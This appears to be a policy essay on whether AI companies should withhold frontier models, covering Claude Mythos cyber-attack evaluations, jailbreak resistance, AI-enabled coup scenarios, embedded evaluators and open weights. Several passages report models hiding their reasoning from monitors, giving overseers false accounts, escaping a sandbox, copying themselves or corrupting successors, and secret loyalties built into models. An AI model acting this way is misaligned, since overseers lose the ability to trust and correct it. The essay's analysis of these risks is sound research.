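OpenAI used the delays to study the risk with outside researchers. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

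There was probably little misuse for the staged release to prevent, though it may have prevented some. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model. That month two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Anyone could download their copy for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of machine-written fake news seems to have followed.

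Many researchers harshly criticized OpenAI at the time. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, complained that it was spreading fear while stopping other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was unsure, and uncertainty is a fair reason for a short delay. But it was guessing at what people might do with the model and had not measured a harmful ability.

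In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. He thinks they have repeated the same routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

### The argument for holding a model back

Anthropic's case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 depends on four claims:

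1. The model gives ordinary users a serious new power to do harm.
2. The company can't yet build safeguards that reliably block that use.
3. Nobody else will soon release an equal model without such safeguards.
4. Defenders can use the time gained to prepare.

If the danger isn't new, or the safeguards work, the company has no reason to hold the model back. If a rival is about to release an equal model, or defenders can't act in time, withholding the model deprives honest users of it and protects hardly anyone.

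The word "new" matters because people could already do a good deal of harm with existing tools. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds to that. GPT-2's marginal risk was low because anyone who wanted to publish a lie could already write one without it.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, it predicted that abilities like Mythos's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not handle them safely. Its case for withholding the model from the public therefore relies heavily on what defenders could do before that happened.

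### What Mythos could do

Anthropic said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company worried most about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into exploits, which are working ways to break in, and combine them into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos showed this ability in Anthropic's internal tests.

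The best outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The institute cautioned that the network was weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the attack, and the model started with access to the network.

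The institute's later results, all from tests in which the models worked without human help, show how quickly this ability grew.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Small and weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
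| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Second network, previously unsolved | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened | 12 of 12 |

The hardened network was much closer to a well-run company's. It had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the designers had spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

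Again, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The testers also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. Even so, if the safeguards fail, the ability to carry out such an attack for a few hundred dollars and without an expert is a serious new power.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

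Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more help from its user.

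Schneier's objection is about finding flaws, and Anthropic partly agrees with him on that point. In a May update, it said that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It claimed that its withheld model had a clearer lead in exploiting flaws, and the British tests in April support that claim. But the model's lead over Opus 4.6 was six steps out of 32, a considerable improvement on a model people could already use rather than a wholly new kind of danger.

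Anthropic's figures for serious flaws look inflated. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. When Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, curl's maintainer confirmed one. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, still considers AI very useful for finding them.

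A company can profit from a frightening announcement and still be right about the danger. Altman's accusation also became less persuasive in September, when OpenAI delayed one of its own models for similar reasons.

### Who got Mythos

The roughly 50 original partners agreed to use Mythos for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic said the 150 or so organisations it invited in June also had to meet its security requirements.

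Members of a private group on the chat service Discord also started using Mythos on 7 April, the first day it was available, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details that had leaked earlier. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems (Tech Brew, 2026). According to Tech Brew's headline, the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

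A programme large enough to protect most important software will probably leak. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 2% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is then 64% with 50 organisations and 98% with 200.

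A curious group's access to Mythos doesn't establish Lindner's conclusion that China must already have the model too. The group also used the model without obtaining its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access after discovering it. Restricted release can keep a model away from most criminals even if a few determined people get through, but it is much weaker protection against a state with patient spies.

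### When safeguards are good enough

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, with filters it now considered robust.

The timing fits both Marcus's suspicion and Anthropic's own account. In April the company made wider release conditional on better safeguards, and it says it spent the following months improving them. It also had a commercial reason to release Fable 5, which cost twice as much as its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The filters' test results are better evidence than the timing.

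Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. But the British institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before the techniques are widely used. This should deter criminals who attack thousands of companies at once, but a spy who wants to break into one ministry might accept the delay and expense.

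A high refusal rate by itself offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches suspicious accounts.

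An advantage of releasing a model with filters instead of withholding it is that people can use its other abilities. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had updated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, but biologists got less out of the release because Fable 5's filters caught most questions about biology and chemistry at launch.

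### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber when Anthropic announced Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer a similar model only to a small set of companies through that programme.

OpenAI took a different approach with Astra. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser's protections and run commands on the computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It then planned to sell Astra to the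 public but limit advanced security work to a small group of testers, and later to a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

Since June, Anthropic has made a similar division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies now restrict particular skills and sell the rest of the model to everyone, which is easier to justify than withholding all of it. But the restrictions can hinder the people they are meant to help. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate defensive work, so a small hospital's only security engineer may have a worse tool than a bank's vetted team.

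### How soon rivals caught up

GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts on the institute's small network, matching the original Mythos result. On 13 May, 36 days after Mythos became public knowledge, Schneier pointed out that anyone could buy GPT-5.5.

Such leads are short because the whole field is moving quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures security tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February the institute estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a company three months behind the leader could automate tasks about 64% as long as those the leader could. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, though the institute had too few long tasks to measure by how much.

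GPT-5.5 had safeguards, however. If its filters stop most attackers, withholding Mythos still has some benefit, even with an equal model on public sale. The more important date is when attackers can use an equal model freely, because someone has published its weights or found a reliable way past its filters. Defenders have to be ready before that date, which is harder to establish.

### How long repairs take

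After someone finds a flaw in software, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. Users remain exposed until they install the patch.

Suppose Mythos found a serious flaw on 7 April and reviewers took four weeks to confirm and report it. Anthropic says maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so users have time to install the patch.

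| Date in 2026 | The flaw | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos finds it | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 5 May | Reviewers report it to the maintainers | |
| 13 May | No patch yet | GPT-5.5 is on public sale by this date |
| 19 May | The maintainers publish a patch | |
| 9 June | Many users still haven't installed the patch | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 3 July | Most users have had time to install it | |

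The repair takes 87 days, so 51 days remain when GPT-5.5 is on sale and 24 when Fable 5 comes out. The restriction would have given users of this software enough time if the filters on both models held until July, but not if an attacker could get past GPT-5.5's filters in May.

Users are especially exposed between the release of a patch and its installation, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Axios reported in June that Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A company that takes a month to install updates therefore cannot count on finishing before attackers have a working exploit.

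Four weeks for review is also optimistic. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. At that rate, the full list probably contained nearly 3,900 such flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

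Anthropic gave good reasons for the low number. Many of its reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes repair flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. About five months into the project, Garrity counted 202 repairs in Anthropic's public record, out of 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs. Even if all 421 repaired flaws were serious, maintainers fixed only about 84 a month, and at that pace they would need almost four years to fix 3,900 serious flaws.

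### What defenders did with the time

Companies with their own engineers made much better use of Mythos. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times the usual number of patches in one release. Together, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, though Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed.

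Defenders without Mythos also made progress. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. This suggests that having people to make repairs mattered at least as much as the strength of the model. A longer restriction would therefore do little for volunteers who already have more reports than they can read. Money and staff would help them more. Anthropic has begun to support an existing scheme that helps maintainers process bug reports.

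Patching sped up across the industry over the year. In October, the project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in the system's core (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Nobody can say how much Project Glasswing contributed, because other AI tools were also improving. But defenders evidently used the time to fix flaws, even if the volunteers fell behind.

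### The attacks so far

The surge in attacks that people feared in April was slow to arrive. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected attacks to increase, because attackers can hand work to AI more freely than defenders can.

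On 24 November the centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined publicly available hacking software with cheap open models, or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers. They exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI let them attack more targets, faster and at lower cost. The centre thought ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

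Keeping Mythos from the public could not have prevented the attacks that the centre described, because the attackers were using old weaknesses and didn't need it. A supporter of restricted release could reply that attackers were using old weaknesses because companies had kept the strongest models from them. This may be partly true, and the December tests show what such models can do without safeguards.

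## Who gains power when the strongest models stay private

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, it also chose which companies could use it. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models that no outside customer could use. Withholding such models keeps them from criminals, but the companies that own them could also misuse them.

Critics of secrecy argue that a few people gain an advantage when only they can use the strongest model. Outsiders can't see what it can do or what its owners use it for, so they can't object or prepare. The owners can also use it to build a better model. If that speeds up their progress more than anyone else's, their advantage grows until no rival, regulator or court can check them.

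Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explained in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* why companies might choose secrecy. Skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, so a model that does their work lets the company move faster without its competitors or regulators seeing. Apollo predicted that the most advanced systems would exist first, "and maybe exclusively", behind closed doors. It warned that a model might escape control while working on its successor, or that a company might gather power without anyone noticing.

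### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which they say is far beyond the models of 2025. They describe three ways it could help a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country.

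One route to power is exclusive access to the strongest models. Companies will probably not sell their most dangerous capabilities, and management may restrict them to a few employees. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity, or a president on grounds of national security. Either would then have millions of expert assistants when nobody else had any. The assistants could look for legal loopholes, plan a propaganda campaign, or hack into an army's robots. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a leader attempting one might not need to control the whole army.

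A leader could also gain power by replacing human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. This would remove the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, and the engineers who might notice that their employer was building something it shouldn't.

The last is to build hidden loyalties into a model, so that it appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. If AI systems had already replaced a company's engineers, an executive could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. Years later, an army might buy those successors and fail to detect the loyalty when testing them.

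The routes can reinforce one another. In the report's fictional example, a Dr Reeves runs a government AI project and gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He alone can consult the best model, which advises him to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to find the hidden instructions. When the president tries to escalate a war, Reeves has the army's robots surround the White House.

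In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates the chance of such a coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, a personal judgement because there are no past cases to count. The scenario also requires an army to hand most of its fighting to machines, and someone would have to build them in factories that people can see. The hidden loyalty is the most speculative part. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but Davidson and colleagues call this deception basic and easy to discover. They wrote in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing.

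A company creates exclusive access simply by not releasing a model, which doesn't require robots. Even if nobody attempts a coup, a company with much better advice than its regulators could outmanoeuvre them in court or in Congress.

### How fast the gap could widen

Suppose a company uses each new model for D months before releasing it, and its models improve r times as fast as they used to. The public is then r × D months behind, measured at the old rate of progress. A three-month delay puts the public three months behind at the old rate, and six months behind if the rate doubles.

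The gap between a company's private and public models stays the same if research moves at a constant speed and the company always waits the same time before releasing a model. The gap widens if research keeps accelerating or the company waits longer. If the company stops releasing its best models altogether, the gap grows every month.

Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a rival four months behind the leader would be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

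AI has not automated research to that degree. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, help its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
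|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). If they did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. This estimate is rough because agents also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, but it shows how much the remaining human work limits the speed. The success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so this limit may not last.

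The best outside estimate of how much a company's AI development has sped up concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

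These figures support the claim that models speed up the building of better models, but they don't yet show one company widening its lead over the others. When METR included other developers' models, it still found an acceleration of about 1.4 times. The difference could mean that Anthropic is gaining on its rivals, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low.

### Why Anthropic says an internal model isn't safe

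Mills reported in Axios in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their unreleased models can be released safely. Her sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit first.

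OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of its models, and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

A model inside a company may have more opportunity to do harm than one sold to the public. Customers get a model with filters and limited permissions, but researchers may let it write the company's code, run experiments and use large amounts of computing power. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as examples a model that runs copies of itself without permission and one that corrupts its successor's training. A thief could also steal the weights.

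Testing a model just before its release is not enough. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that such testing suits products like cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so tests on the finished model couldn't have caught it.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from the model itself or the people who control it. Some of Mills's sources nevertheless want the top companies to keep frontier models internal and sell products based on them for fields such as science and mathematics. Without better control of the models, this would leave the danger of an escape and give the companies more power.

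### Whether competition is enough

One objection to the fear of dominance is that no company dominates. OpenAI matched the original Mythos result on the British hacking test within weeks. Even Davidson and colleagues, who expect the number of leading developers to shrink, note that some of their own evidence suggests otherwise. In a dataset of the most expensive models, they counted four groups of developers between 2000 and 2020 and more than 20 after that.

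Competition makes a coup harder. If one company's model has a hidden loyalty, a rival with an equally good model may be able to detect it. An army can also buy from several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, so that no single executive could turn all its machines against it.

Rivals can keep up only if they speed up by about as much as the leader. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and progresses at double the old speed, while its rival progresses at one and a half times the old speed. After a year, the lead has grown to nine months of ordinary progress. Secrecy makes it harder for the rival to respond, since it may not know how far behind it is. The leader can't hide everything, because employees change jobs and companies like to announce impressive results. For example, an unreleased version of Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years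 old, which an Anthropic mathematician presented.

Competition also does less to protect people outside the companies. If five firms keep their best models private, they may restrain one another, but the public, the courts and most of Congress will remain far behind all of them. A president could demand access from all five. Competition may also discourage caution, because a company that stops to test a model falls behind rivals that don't. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory, so he evidently doubts that competition will keep the industry safe.

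### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can inspect a private model without the company releasing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to get access like an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish information that would help attackers or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

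METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic, whose risk reports it reviews. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put the figure just below two and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning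 threshold, which the public would not have learned from Anthropic's own report.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment. The company said this was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since such information would help rivals who might be less careful. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, because nobody else can check its reasoning.

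*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also says METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

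METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence against the charge that it isn't independent, and it took no payment for the November assessment. The other two objections are stronger. That assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

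OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Altman promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. They may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

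These programmes mostly examine whether a model misbehaves, but the argument about power also concerns misconduct by the model's owners. Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. That might uncover some kinds of hidden loyalty, especially if Apollo can see the training data. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a secret objective. Teams with the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

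Such a study would probably not detect a chief executive who asks an obedient model for help in outwitting Congress. Davidson and colleagues recommend keeping records of how people inside the company use its models, and applying security measures to senior executives too. An evaluator who could read the records of executives' model use would check their conduct better than one who only tests the model. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, but they approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

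### What state laws require

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues noted that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires some disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are confidential, so officials learn more than the public does. A company must also publish a report on a new model when it releases it, but not if it keeps the model internal.

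The law also focuses on accidents and attacks rather than power. It defines a catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, and a company might quietly gain a huge advantage over everyone else without causing any of these. But a regulator who knows that a company has a dangerous internal model can at least ask who uses it.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike METR's access,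 these audits don't depend on the company's goodwill. Their value will depend on whether the auditors can see internal models and how much of their findings the public can read.

### Staff who speak out

Regulators can't ask about a model they have never heard of, so they often depend on employees to tell them. California forbids large developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections mainly cover staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an executive misuse a model might have to rely on general laws that protect people who report illegal conduct. Those laws might not protect an engineer who reports that a model has a secret loyalty, because building one into a model might not be illegal in itself.

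More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, so the companies have not silenced their staff. Their willingness to talk is an important protection for now, but that protection will weaken if AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what the company is doing. Companies could preserve this protection by keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages of development, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, even after AI could do all the work.

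### Sharing what is safe to share

A company can also reduce its advantage by sharing the abilities that are least dangerous if misused. Davidson and colleagues would keep weapons design under close government supervision, but want companies to share general reasoning and strategic advice widely, ideally with everyone. If sharing these abilities with everyone is too risky, they would give them to many people inside the company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches. A senator's staff could then examine a president's plan with a model as good as the one the president's advisers used to write it.

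Anthropic already does this in Claude Fable 5, using filters to share most of the model's abilities. The method is harder to apply to strategy and persuasion, because the same advice can help someone win an election fairly or undermine it. It also works only if the filters are reliable, and the staff who spoke to Mills doubt that they are for the newest models.

Publishing a model's results is safer than releasing the model, but it shares much less. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October without releasing the model that wrote them. Mathematicians can use the proofs, but OpenAI still chooses which problems the model works on.

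## The case for broad access and open weights

People who object to private models propose either wide paid access to the strongest models, which the company would still run, or publishing the weights. Some of the usual arguments for openness support both proposals, but others support only publishing the weights.

### What each proposal would achieve

Paid access lets more people use a model but leaves control with its developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable. Someone who has the weights can change those rules. The argument for dispersing power therefore mainly supports open weights, although paid access would at least let a regulator's staff use a model as good as the one a company's lawyers can buy.

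To be independent, smaller countries also need the weights. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can't lose it overnight, as foreign customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and it doesn't have to send confidential records abroad. Some countries outside the United States and China also have their own developers. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral, a Paris company, had published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). But a downloaded model becomes outdated, so a country that relies on open weights still needs somebody to keep publishing new ones.

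Outside researchers need different levels of access for different kinds of work. A researcher who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous advice can buy access and ask it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that this is often enough for testing, but say that research on how a model works inside needs almost complete access. Published weights also let others repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some legitimate studies need a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress. Neither paid access nor published weights would necessarily give researchers the training data, which they need to trace the source of a model's biases.

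Paid access provides most of the benefit for defence against hackers. Anthropic's business customers, for example, used a publicly sold model to patch many flaws. Open weights help defenders when they can't send their code to another company or when filters block their honest requests. But open weights also help attackers avoid those filters, so defence is a weak reason to prefer open weights to paid access.

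Open models do more to lower prices than closed ones, because any hosting company can sell the same open model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, charges half as much for its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi, so closed models can be cheap too. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which open models greatly reduce the cost of any task they can do, while closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

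### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems that extremely advanced AI would create. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. By openness he mainly meant promptly publishing code and scientific ideas, but publishing weights helps rivals in a similar way.

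Openness could ease the political problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI if all developers have the same algorithms. But Bostrom thought this equality would make the control problem worse. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to build and test controls on a finished system. If its lead is shorter than that, it must either skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

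He also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because developers who share code may share its flaws. He expected openness to do more good than harm in the near term, but thought closer competition would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe later. He had few reservations about openness on safety techniques and a developer's goals.

A developer could try to get both benefits by starting open and closing later. Bostrom argued that a promise of openness doesn't protect against monopoly if the developer can withdraw it at the critical time. OpenAI, whose commitment to openness he discussed, later kept the weights of its strongest models private.

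Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, programmers can fix them fairly easily, and automatic updates deliver the fixes. Seger and colleagues argue that the balance probably shifts towards attackers when developers publish a highly capable AI model. Developers often can't find the cause of a model's bad behaviour, their fixes are rarely complete, and they can't make users install them. An attacker can also retrain the model for new harmful uses.

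Publishing one model can make others less secure. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used open models to find strings of characters that made the models comply with forbidden requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The paper argued that publishing models openly had brought large net benefits so far, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. It suggested that developers could meanwhile release models in stages, give researchers special access, and let the public take part in important decisions.

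### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues answered that warnings about open models rarely measured the right thing. A model that explains how to make a virus adds little danger if Wikipedia already explains it. What matters is marginal risk, and the comparison should include closed models as well as older tools. To estimate it, a researcher should:

1. identify the threat and who would carry it out
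2. establish how serious it is without open models
3. establish how well existing defences work
4. look for evidence of added harm
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven studies that the group examined, including the cybersecurity part of Seger and colleagues' paper, did not complete all the steps.

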